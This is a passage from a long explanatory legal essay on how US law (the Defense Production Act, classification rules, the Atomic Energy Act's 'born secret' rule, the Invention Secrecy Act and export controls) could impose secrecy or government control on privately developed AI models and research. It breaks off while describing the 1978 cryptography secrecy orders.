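# US legal authorities that could place private AI work under state secrecy or control

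## What would count as state control of private AI work?

Several US federal statutes give officials power over technology that private companies develop with their own money. Congress wrote most of them for nuclear weapons, wartime industry or foreign trade, but in 2026 they figured in two disputes over artificial intelligence. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defense, against the AI company Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. Both disputes are about how much control existing law gives the government over privately built AI.

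### Four kinds of control

People who talk about the government "taking control" of AI can mean four quite different things.

Secrecy sounds like the mildest form of control. The government orders a developer not to publish a result or show a model to outsiders, but the developer otherwise keeps what it has and may go on working with it. Under a restriction on use, everyone may know about the model but only approved people may run it. For instance, the developer might need a licence before it serves customers in certain countries. Under compelled supply, the developer has to provide the model to the government, perhaps ahead of paying customers or for purposes that the developer's own terms of service forbid. The government could also take possession, for example by copying the files, occupying the data centre or putting its own managers in charge of the firm.

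In practice, these four kinds of control overlap. A company that may not show its model to anyone still owns it, but loses most of the value of owning it. A rule against giving foreigners access can shut out a laboratory's own foreign researchers, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export" (Massey, *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, 2025). The distinctions still matter because each kind of control needs its own legal authority. For example, a statute that lets officials silence a developer does not also let them use its model.

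### What a developer holds

Massey, a lawyer in the Marine Corps, divides AI into computing power, data and algorithms, but the legal questions require a more detailed list. A developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer also has the code that trains and runs the model, the training methods (which data to use, in what order, with what adjustments), and research results, some of which are meant for publication. It owns or rents computing facilities, and its staff know much of the method from memory.

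Each statute covers only certain things, so whether it applies depends on what the government wants to control. The Defense Production Act covers "materials, services, and facilities". A data centre is obviously a facility, and running a model for a customer looks like a service, but lawyers could dispute whether model weights are a material. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies only to inventions described in a patent application, so it doesn't cover a training technique that a company never tries to patent.

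*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It relies on *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case in which, by the paper's account, the appeals court declined to treat code as speech if it only instructs a machine. The paper concedes that the case is not binding and that the question remains open.

Weights are unusual property because the government could take a copy and leave the developer with its own, which it could not do with a steel mill. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, little is left to keep secret. Massey points out that using open-source software requires no transaction, so controls that operate on transactions tend to miss it. An agency with the weights could run today's model, but to build the next one it would probably also need the methods,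 the computers and the people.

### Where the power comes from, and the main objections to it

A statute is a law that Congress passes. Agencies issue regulations under statutes, and those regulations bind the public as far as the statute allows. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for example, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch, and it must rest on a power in the Constitution or a statute. Without a statute, it mostly directs officials, not companies. For example, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump's AI order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, but left the oversight framework voluntary for developers and expressly ruled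 out mandatory licensing.

Developers who want to resist an order will usually reach for one of three doctrines.

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it takes place, and courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They treat a licensing scheme for releasing models as an administrative prior restraint, which they expect courts to permit if the scheme gives developers enough procedural protection.

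A taking occurs when the government appropriates private property, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for it. A developer who proves a taking generally receives compensation but doesn't necessarily get the property back.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an official claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The doctrine is most restrictive for old statutes, because a judge may doubt that Congress meant a 1950 phrase about materials and facilities to give the government control of the AI industry. Mark and Scher conclude from this doctrine, and from administrative law more broadly, that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could run an approval system for AI models. They are discussing proposed laws, though. For existing emergency powers, the government could reply that Congress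 chose broad words on purpose because nobody can list in advance what a future war will require.

### Why ordinary classification stops short

The government ordinarily can't classify a private AI model as Top Secret, even a dangerous one, because the rules of the classification system don't allow it.

The classification system rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information for the first time only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or [...] under the control of" the US government, and it must fall into one of eight listed categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

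Advanced AI could easily meet most of the conditions for classification. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to it. Suppose a company, using its own money and no government data, finds a training method that makes models far better at breaking into computer networks. An official with Top Secret authority would have little trouble describing the damage that disclosure could cause. Basic scientific research is exempt only if it is not clearly related to national security, so the exemption might not help the company much. The second condition does help, because the government doesn't own the method, didn't produce it or pay anyone to produce it, and doesn't control it.

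The rest of the Obama administration's order fits that reading. It defines "information" by the same ownership test. Its sanctions apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, a list that does not include companies with no such tie to the government.

The weakest point in this protection is probably the word "control", which the order does not define. An aggressive lawyer might argue that once a separate statute lets an agency decide who may see a model, the model is under government control and officials can classify it. That argument fails unless such a statute already applies. A President could also issue a new order without the ownership test, without asking Congress. But the new order probably would not bind an independent company, because the President would still need a source of legal power over private parties, and the company would immediately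 challenge the order as a prior restraint.

NASA's *§ 1203.405* (1979), a regulation on proprietary information, covers cases where the agency declines to fund a private proposal but believes it would deserve classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction". Staff should then explain why, unless security prevents them, and instruct the proposer to protect the document as though it were classified while another agency gives an advisory opinion. The legal basis for that instruction looks weaker than the word "instruct" suggests, because the regulation itself treats the proposal as outside government jurisdiction.

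The one large exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which takes precedence over the order. The Act has its own category of secret nuclear information, Restricted Data, which applies no matter who produced the information.

### How a contract changes the position

A developer can bring itself inside the classification system by agreement. For example, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying a March 2026 report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a plan to put a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and train it there on classified material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. When the plan was reported, models on classified networks could read such material but could not be trained on it.

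*§ 117.13 Classification* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires contractors who incorporate classified information into other material, or generate it in new form, to carry over its classification markings. After training on intelligence reports, the weights of the Pentagon's copy would very plausibly need those markings. The commercial model that the Pentagon copied would not, because it contains none of that material.

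It is harder to determine whether a technique is classified. If the company's engineers develop a better training method while performing the contract, the answer depends largely on the contract security classification specification, which must identify the specific elements that need protection. The company may be able to advise on the drafting, but once the specification is in force, the company must comply with all of it, and the contracting agency makes the final decision on what is classified. The eCFR rule does let a contractor challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel if it gets no response within 120 days, but the contractor must keep protecting the information in the meantime.

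Work that a contractor does outside its classified contracts can be classified only if it meets two conditions. It must incorporate classified information to which the contractor already had access, and the government must own it at least in part, have produced it or had it produced, or control it. So a military contract does not turn all of a company's research into government information. As of July 20, 2026, the rule still takes this test from the 2009 order and makes the same exception for privately generated Restricted Data.

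An agency can also share its knowledge in a form that restricts the developer less. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation may be about building such weapons. It prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. Anthropic's *Nuclear Safeguards for AI* recounts that the company turned the list into a filter for its own models.

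These arrangements are no longer rare. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements on May 1, 2026 to admit AI systems from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX to its classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was preparing to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work by October. A contractor is still bound by secrecy after a classified contract ends. Under the eCFR rule, it must return material the government supplied or was due to receive. By default, it may keep copies of government material for two years, during which the classification terms still apply.

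### The five main instruments

If a developer has signed no such contract, the government would need a statute. The table lists the five most important ones, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency.

| Instrument | Trigger | Object | Duty imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
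| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Information fits the statutory definition of Restricted Data; no official has to act first | Data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or its use to produce energy | Protect the data and do not pass it to anyone without authorisation |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Someone applies for a patent, and a reviewing agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security | The invention described in the application | Obey a secrecy order, which forbids the applicant to disclose the invention; the Patent Office withholds the patent meanwhile |
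| DPA, Title I | The President, or an agency acting for the President, judges the step necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | Materials, services and facilities | Accept and fill rated orders ahead of other orders; follow allocations, which decide how those resources go out and on what conditions |
| Export controls (ECRA and EAR) | Someone exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled item, makes a deemed export, or supports certain foreign military, intelligence or weapons activities | Goods, software and technology; certain activities of US persons | Obtain any licence that the rules require before going ahead, and keep to its conditions |
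| IEEPA | The President declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that arises wholly or substantially abroad | Transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest | Stop the transaction, freeze the property, or follow the conditions that the government sets |

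## Does the "born secret" rule for nuclear information reach AI?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the major exception to the ownership test that keeps most private work out of the classification system. Under the Act, a physicist with no government ties can write something that is legally secret from the moment it exists. This "born secret" rule probably covers some of what an AI model could produce about nuclear weapons. It does not cover AI research in general, and extending it that far would take a new statute.

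### What the Act makes secret

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects: designing, making or using atomic weapons; producing special nuclear material; and using that material to generate energy (42 U.S.C. 2014(y)). The Code of Federal Regulations repeats this definition almost word for word. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

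Information can be secret under this definition before any official has seen it, because Congress decided in advance that the whole subject needed protection. Quist calls such information "born classified" in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002). He explains that the rule is based on the assumption that a new atomic discovery might matter so much to national security that it needs control immediately. If information became secret only after an official classified it, the discoverer could publish it first.

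Congress considered a narrower rule before it passed the 1946 Act, the predecessor of the present one. The first draft left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only the related technical information. A witness told the Senate committee that, in his experience, science and practical know-how were mixed "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, while Congress was working on the bill, and the final Act covered nearly everything.

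Information leaves the category when officials release it. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (section 2162) requires them to release data that can be published without "undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter and allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect security. The Energy Department makes most of these decisions, having inherited powers that the Code still assigns to the old Atomic Energy Commission. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department has to agree, and the President settles any dispute. Since 2013, the Code has also let the two departments return some weapon-design information to the category.

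Under the current regulations, new information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is presumed to be Restricted Data until the Department of Energy's Office of Classification makes a determination. An added step for private work is a little hard to reconcile with this rule. When people in the United States generate information outside a government contract, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine whether it is Restricted Data. They must make the determination in writing and cannot delegate it.

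This could mean that a private discovery is secret from birth and the Secretary's signature only confirms it, or that nobody can enforce the secrecy until the Secretary signs. The statute favours the first reading because its definition requires no signature. But most of the Act's penalties depend on what the defendant had reason to believe, and a defendant who had never heard from the Secretary would have a decent argument on that point.

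### What the government has to prove

In the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data* (section 2274) applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not, and passes it on. *Receipt of Restricted Data* punishes people who acquire it, but only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 2277 covers a narrower group but has a lower threshold. *Injunction proceedings* (section 2280) lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation before it happens.

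| Section | Who it covers | State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone who communicates Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Up to life in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both |
| 2274(b) | Anyone who communicates Restricted Data | Reason to believe that the data will be used for either of those ends | Up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both |
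| 2277 | Current and former federal employees, service members, contractors and nuclear licensees, and the employees of those contractors and licensees | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is not authorised | A fine of up to $12,500 |
| 2280 | Anyone who has violated the Act or is about to | None of its own, but the government must show an actual or imminent violation | A court order |

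Section 2277 carries only a small fine, but it matters to AI developers because it covers contractors of any federal agency, and several AI companies now sell to the Pentagon. Its text does not require that the data come from the contract. An engineer at such a company could violate the section by knowingly sending Restricted Data to an uncleared colleague, even without intending to harm anyone.

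The injunction power has no mental element of its own, but the government still has to identify a violation. Against a publisher with no government ties, it would normally cite section 2274(b), which has a "reason to believe" standard. The government relied on both the injunction power and section 2274(b) in 1979.

### How private research came under the rule

In the early years almost nobody outside the government produced Restricted Data. The Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission ran the laboratories, and the government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country. The commission's first well-known clash with a private publisher came in March 1950, when it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed, and by Quist's account it destroyed 3,000 copies it had already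 printed.

After the 1954 Act opened nuclear power to business, the commission began in 1955 to issue permits that let firms see Restricted Data for civil purposes. In the mid-to-late 1960s, four permit holders were doing private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The commission asked them to stop, and all four did.

Firms can still get permits for access to Restricted Data, but the terms are demanding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, a company working on uranium enrichment must send the Energy Department quarterly technical reports, open its experimental equipment to inspection, and license its resulting patents to the government at reasonable royalties. It must also waive certain claims to compensation and agree not to share Restricted Data, including data it developed itself, with anyone the department hasn't approved.

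At the end of the 1960s, KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, wanted to produce fusion energy by firing lasers at small pellets of fuel. The company was spending its own money on a civilian energy source, but some of the physics overlaps with that of thermonuclear weapons, and the commission regarded parts of the work as Restricted Data. After a dispute, the commission let the company continue under an agreement that kept the work within the secrecy rules. Neither side took the question of the commission's power to a final court ruling.

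The commission had made an exception for new methods of enriching uranium, which covered laser enrichment. Researchers could work openly on any method other than gaseous diffusion or the centrifuge until it showed a "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities of special nuclear material". Quist jokes that such information is classified only when it reaches "adolescence". On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX, a laser process developed in Australia, was Restricted Data. This was the first use of a written procedure the department had adopted in 1998. An older version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), also required a public notice of any such decision, drafted to protect both national security and the private party's interests.

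The companies in these episodes mostly cooperated, so there is very little case law on whether the government may constitutionally impose secrecy on research it neither funded nor owned. Quist knows of only one lawsuit against a private party who refused to comply.

### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 the political monthly *The Progressive* planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He wanted to show that secrecy around nuclear weapons mostly kept citizens out of the debate about them. The Energy Department read the draft and told the magazine that parts of it were Restricted Data. The magazine refused to cut them, and the government sued.

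Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order in early March 1979 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government conceded the underlying science was public. It argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This argument did not depend on Morland having seen a secret document.

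Warren found that the article contained concepts that were not generally known and could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes the resources of a state. He read the word "communicates" in section 2274 to include publishing in a magazine, and rejected the argument that the section was too vague to apply. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because this time Congress had passed a statute that provided for an injunction.

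He acknowledged that wrongly stopping the article would be a serious infringement of a fundamental right, but thought that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which no later ruling could undo. He also doubted that the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The magazine appealed, and the appeals court heard argument in September. A few days later the *Madison Press Connection*, a small local newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its suit, the appeals court dismissed the case without deciding it, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

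The case is weak authority because it is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which no other court has to follow. But it shows that a judge may apply the Act to someone with no clearance who worked from open sources. It also shows that this kind of secrecy is fragile when the underlying information is public, because the injunction became useless as soon as a second amateur did similar work. A capable AI model could make that kind of synthesis available to many amateurs.

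### When a model produces weapon-design information

If a user gets a chatbot to write accurate, unpublished details of how a nuclear weapon works, that text is data concerning the design of atomic weapons, and the definition of Restricted Data does not require a human author. Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" of liability for communicating Restricted Data, even if the model only combined public sources, because Morland did the same. They also say the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 from public information.

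I think the claim about coverage is right if the phrase "all data concerning" has its ordinary meaning, but liability is less certain than claimed.

Section 2274(b) requires reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren more or less inferred this state of mind from the danger of the information itself. They add that developers have supplied further evidence of it by warning publicly about nuclear misuse, as Anthropic did in October 2024. But a general warning that models may soon pose nuclear risks falls short of reason to believe that one answer to one user will injure the country. *The Progressive* had a finished text, and the government had told it which parts were the problem. A developer usually doesn't learn what its model wrote until after the user has read it, and may never learn.

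The developer's position would get much worse once the Energy Department had notified it of a specific failure. A developer that kept serving the model unchanged would look much like a magazine that went to press after a warning. An injunction then seems more likely than a prosecution, because the government would mainly want to stop the outputs.

It's also unclear how the Act treats wrong answers. Models often produce technical text that is plausible but false. The definition has no accuracy requirement, so a false design might count. But the government would have difficulty showing that such a design could injure anyone, and arguing this in open court might require revealing which parts were right.

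### Are the weights themselves secret?

Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them. They think that perhaps only the outputs of a closed model would be born secret if its developer can filter it effectively.

This distinction doesn't fit the statute very well. A document in a safe is still Restricted Data, and similarly a filter should affect whether the developer communicates the information but not what the weights contain. It probably matters more whether the information is in the weights at all. If a model memorised a secret passage from its training data and can recite it, the weights file plausibly falls within the regulations' definition of classified matter, which covers anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If the model can only work out the answer through a long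 chain of reasoning, the weights hold an ability, and nobody considered Phillips's similar ability to be Restricted Data before he wrote his paper.

No court has ruled on whether the "born secret" rule applies to AI. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them after release. Under the regulations, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so it could remain legally secret even after spreading across the internet in a model.

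### When a test draws the information out

Safety testers look for dangerous outputs on purpose, which creates a legal problem. Quist explains that the Act does not forbid a person to generate Restricted Data, but does forbid passing it to unauthorised people. He notes that someone without a clearance could originate Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

A tester might get a model to produce what looks like real weapon-design information. Running the test would probably be lawful, but posting the transcript would be dangerous, and even sharing it with the rest of the safety team could be a problem. Section 2274(b) seems a poor fit for a tester who shares a transcript only to fix the model, because that tester has little reason to believe that anyone will use it against the United States. Section 2277 fits better if the employer is a federal contractor. It requires only reason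 to believe that the data is restricted and that the recipient is not authorised, and a tester who set out to find restricted data would struggle to deny having reason to believe the data was restricted.

### When a powerful model has no nuclear content

If a company trained a model that could break into almost any computer network but contained nothing about nuclear weapons, material or energy, the model would not be Restricted Data, even though it might be more dangerous than most of what the Energy Department protects. The definition depends on the subject of the information, not on how dangerous it is. The Act also states that the department has no power to restrict information except as "this or any other law" grants it.

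The government could try to stretch the word "concerning" by arguing that a training method concerns weapon design if it produces models good enough at physics to design a weapon. But the same argument would cover physics textbooks and fast computers. A court would be very unlikely to accept it, particularly under the major questions doctrine.

### How developers and the Energy Department test models now

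Most people who build AI models lack security clearances, so those who know which nuclear answers are correct can't tell them. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its December 2024 system card for the o1 model. It had tested the model's nuclear knowledge without classified information or Restricted Data, and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department's involvement.

The regulations make informal help difficult. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because confirming it can do more damage than the original text. An access permit would not solve this, since permits under the Code of Federal Regulations exclude information about the design, manufacture or use of weapons.

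One workable arrangement is for cleared government experts to test the model themselves and give the developer guidance it is allowed to see. An example is the National Nuclear Security Administration's list of warning signs, which Anthropic turned into a filter. Anthropic can use it to look for conversations that resemble an attempt to build a weapon without learning the facts that would help somebody build one. But outsiders and most of Anthropic's staff can't check whether the filter flags the right conversations.

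Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller developers as they approach the same capabilities. They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Act, and a clear process for getting it evaluated. Their proposal would cover AI systems that can do scientific research on their own and might reconstruct secrets using tools. It seems sensible, although a detailed public threshold could reveal what the government considers sensitive.

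### Does the Act override state AI laws?

Under the doctrine of field preemption, federal law can displace state law, even where Congress has not said so, if it regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may preempt state AI rules on nuclear information. Their example is SB 1047, a bill the California legislature passed in 2024. It would have made developers liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons their models helped create. The governor vetoed it, so no court considered the question.

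Part of their argument, that the Act has no savings clause (a provision that preserves other laws), is not quite right. Section 2279 of the U.S. Code provides that the Act's criminal sections on Restricted Data "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". A similar provision, which Quist quotes, covers the sections on controlling information, but it bars government agencies from acting inconsistently with those sections. Neither provision settles the matter. Congress may have been thinking mainly of other federal secrecy laws, but neither provision is limited to federal law.

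The Supreme Court's nuclear cases support both federal control and some state authority. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Court treated the safety of nuclear plants as a matter for federal regulation but upheld a California moratorium on new plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. In *Silkwood* (1984), it allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law against a company that processed plutonium, even though federal regulators supervised the plant's safety. *Silkwood* would lend some support to a state law that made developers pay for nuclear harm after the fact.

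A state law that required developers to report the results of nuclear tests on their models to state officials would be much more vulnerable to preemption. If a report contained Restricted Data and the officials had no clearance, the developer could not obey the state without breaking federal law. Preemption under the Atomic Energy Act would not affect the chemical, biological and cyber parts of a state law.

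### Would a similar rule work for AI research?

Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, comparing chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. In their version, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify particular forms of research, including private research, and publishing classified research would carry penalties like those for other classified information. This is milder than the nuclear rule, because an agency would have to classify the research before it became secret. A "born secret" rule for AI would have to define the secret subject in the statute.

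Some historical evidence suggests that withholding a few results can matter. In 1940, before the government showed much interest, physicists in the United States agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission. One withheld paper showed that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon incorrectly and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German effort might have gone significantly differently if its scientists had seen the American result. AI research could plausibly contain a few results of similar importance.

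Leo Szilard, the physicist who had pushed hardest for withholding the papers, told the Senate in 1945 that secrecy had also slowed the American project badly by keeping research teams strictly separate. He believed that the United States could otherwise have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe. A secrecy rule for AI could slow safety research in the same way, since researchers who study how models fail often need details of how the models work.

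The bigger difficulty is defining what the rule would cover. Congress could define Restricted Data because its three subjects are physical: a type of weapon, a short list of materials, and the energy those materials produce. Lawyers dispute borderline cases, but most research clearly falls outside the definition. In AI, the techniques behind a dangerous model often also improve translation software and coding assistants. A rule covering "all data concerning" the training of advanced models would therefore cover most of the industry and much of university computer science. A narrower rule would have to separate dangerous techniques from ordinary ones, and Congress gave up on a similar distinction in 1946.

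Congress also adopted the nuclear rule at an unusually convenient time. Most of the information came from government laboratories, so the rule largely protected secrets the government already held. Advanced AI, by contrast, began in companies and universities that published much of their early work, and it already has an enormous commercial market. When a nuclear industry began to develop in the 1950s, Congress loosened the controls so that businesses could use the information. Officials later decided that some of the declassification had gone too far, especially after India's nuclear test in 1974.

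Mark and Scher note that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon. It is hard to know how much secrecy contributed to this, because a group would also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and closely guarded. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI, but companies buy them in huge numbers for ordinary purposes, and running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it.

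If Congress wanted a secrecy rule for AI, the old exception for new enrichment methods might be a better model than the "born secret" rule itself. Under that exception, secrecy began only when a method showed a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of nuclear material. An AI version could leave research open until a technique demonstrably gave models a specified dangerous capability. Someone would still have to measure that capability before the researchers published, and AI has no measure as settled as a quantity of enriched uranium.

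## Can patent secrecy orders keep AI research from being published?

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. 181-188) covers inventions in any field, unlike the nuclear rule. An agency can use it to stop a company from disclosing an invention, even one the company paid for and owns. But the Act depends on a patent application, so an AI developer largely escapes it by never filing or by publishing before an order arrives.

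### From application to order

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, which is a problem if the invention has military value. Officials ordered secrecy for some applications during both world wars, and in 1951 Congress made the practice permanent.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every patent application, including provisional applications, which are short filings that secure an early date. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), a former Commissioner for Patents estimated that secrecy work involves "only a few dozen" of the office's 10,000 or so employees. These employees check applications against a list of sensitive technologies from the defense agencies. The 1971 list included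 chemical weapons, but also inflatable boats and solar generators, according to Nestor's 2026 law-review note, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. The government has since released a 2009 edition, but it blacked out almost everything below the broad headings. A developer therefore can't find out whether the current list mentions AI training methods.

If the Commissioner thinks that disclosing a private invention might be detrimental to national security, the USPTO must show the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and any other agency the President has designated. If one of them concludes that disclosure would be detrimental, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The threshold is lower for inventions in which the government has a property interest. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, as of July 2026, requires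 an order for these inventions if the head of the interested agency thinks disclosure "might" be detrimental. The Act does not define "detrimental", and the applicant may never learn the reason for the order.

Some secrecy orders are stricter than others. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes a mild type that permits foreign filing in certain countries and prohibits only disclosures that would be unlawful exports. Another type requires the applicant to treat classified data in the application like any other classified material. A general secrecy order covers the remaining cases. The standard wording for secrecy orders forbids disclosure to anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the applicant's own employees. Even the mild type could stop a laboratory from posting a paper online, because foreigners could read it.

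A secrecy order lasts one year, but an agency can renew it repeatedly by giving notice that the national interest still requires it. During a war or declared national emergency, the Act keeps orders in force without yearly renewal. A House committee found in a 1980 report that President Truman's 1950 emergency had allowed orders to continue without review until March 1979. The USPTO now describes orders as renewed yearly.

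Anyone who willfully breaks an order risks up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The applicant can also lose the patent application and any right to compensation. Applicants can petition the USPTO to lift or loosen an order, but the office forwards the petition to the appropriate defense agency, which decides it. Applicants can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and about 20 to modify one or permit some disclosure.

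The Act also stops applicants from avoiding the screening by filing abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to seek a foreign patent on it, unless six months have passed since the US filing without a secrecy order. The US application counts as a request for that licence. An inventor who files abroad without one can lose the US patent. The requirement covers patent filings, so a researcher would not need this licence to present a paper abroad.

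### What the government pays

Section 183 lets an applicant claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order and for the government's use of the invention. The applicant can petition the responsible agency from when the USPTO finds that the application would succeed without the order until six years after the patent issues. If the applicant and the agency can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. An applicant who wants to sue without petitioning first has to wait for the patent, which the USPTO can't issue until the order ends.

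The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". Lost profits are hard to prove when the law forbade the applicant to discuss the invention with customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records one settlement, from December 2015, in which Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic received $63,000. They had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles.

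Patent law excludes abstract ideas, so an examiner might reject an AI training method as abstract mathematics. The developer could appeal, but under current procedure the USPTO won't schedule a hearing while a secrecy order is in force unless the Commissioner specifically directs it. The developer could therefore have to keep the method secret for years without reaching the stage at which it can claim compensation.

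### How many orders are in force

The table draws on *Invention Secrecy Activity*, where the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked government secrecy, publishes the USPTO's figures. The last column gives "John Doe" orders as a share of new orders. These are orders on private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in. Fiscal years end on September 30.

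| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | John Doe | Share of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

Over the five years, 76 of 674 new orders, or about 11 percent, were John Doe orders. The annual count varies too much for a single year's share to be meaningful. New orders nearly tripled in 2024, when the Navy sponsored 168 and the Air Force 113. IPWatchdog's figure of about 50 orders a year, from some 600,000 applications, is therefore out of date.

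The figures for 2025 are less certain because the federation's table stops at 2024 and the USPTO's 2025 and 2026 notices on the program don't include these counts. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated after its original date, gives 6,543 orders in force, 102 new orders and 30 rescissions. *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video from February 2026, gives the same total and adds that 18 of the orders issued in 2025 were John Doe orders, which would be about 18 percent of the new ones. The figures are consistent, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

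No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be publicly known as of October 2026. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the published figures don't break orders down by technology and recipients can't describe their inventions. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) also notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders can't tell how far the program extends.

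### The cryptography orders of 1978

The best precedent for AI is probably cryptography in the late 1970s, when university researchers and small companies were beginning to do work that previously only the National Security Agency (NSA) had done, for the most part.

George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts that the Patent Office did not justify the order, say how long it would last or tell him whether he could appeal.

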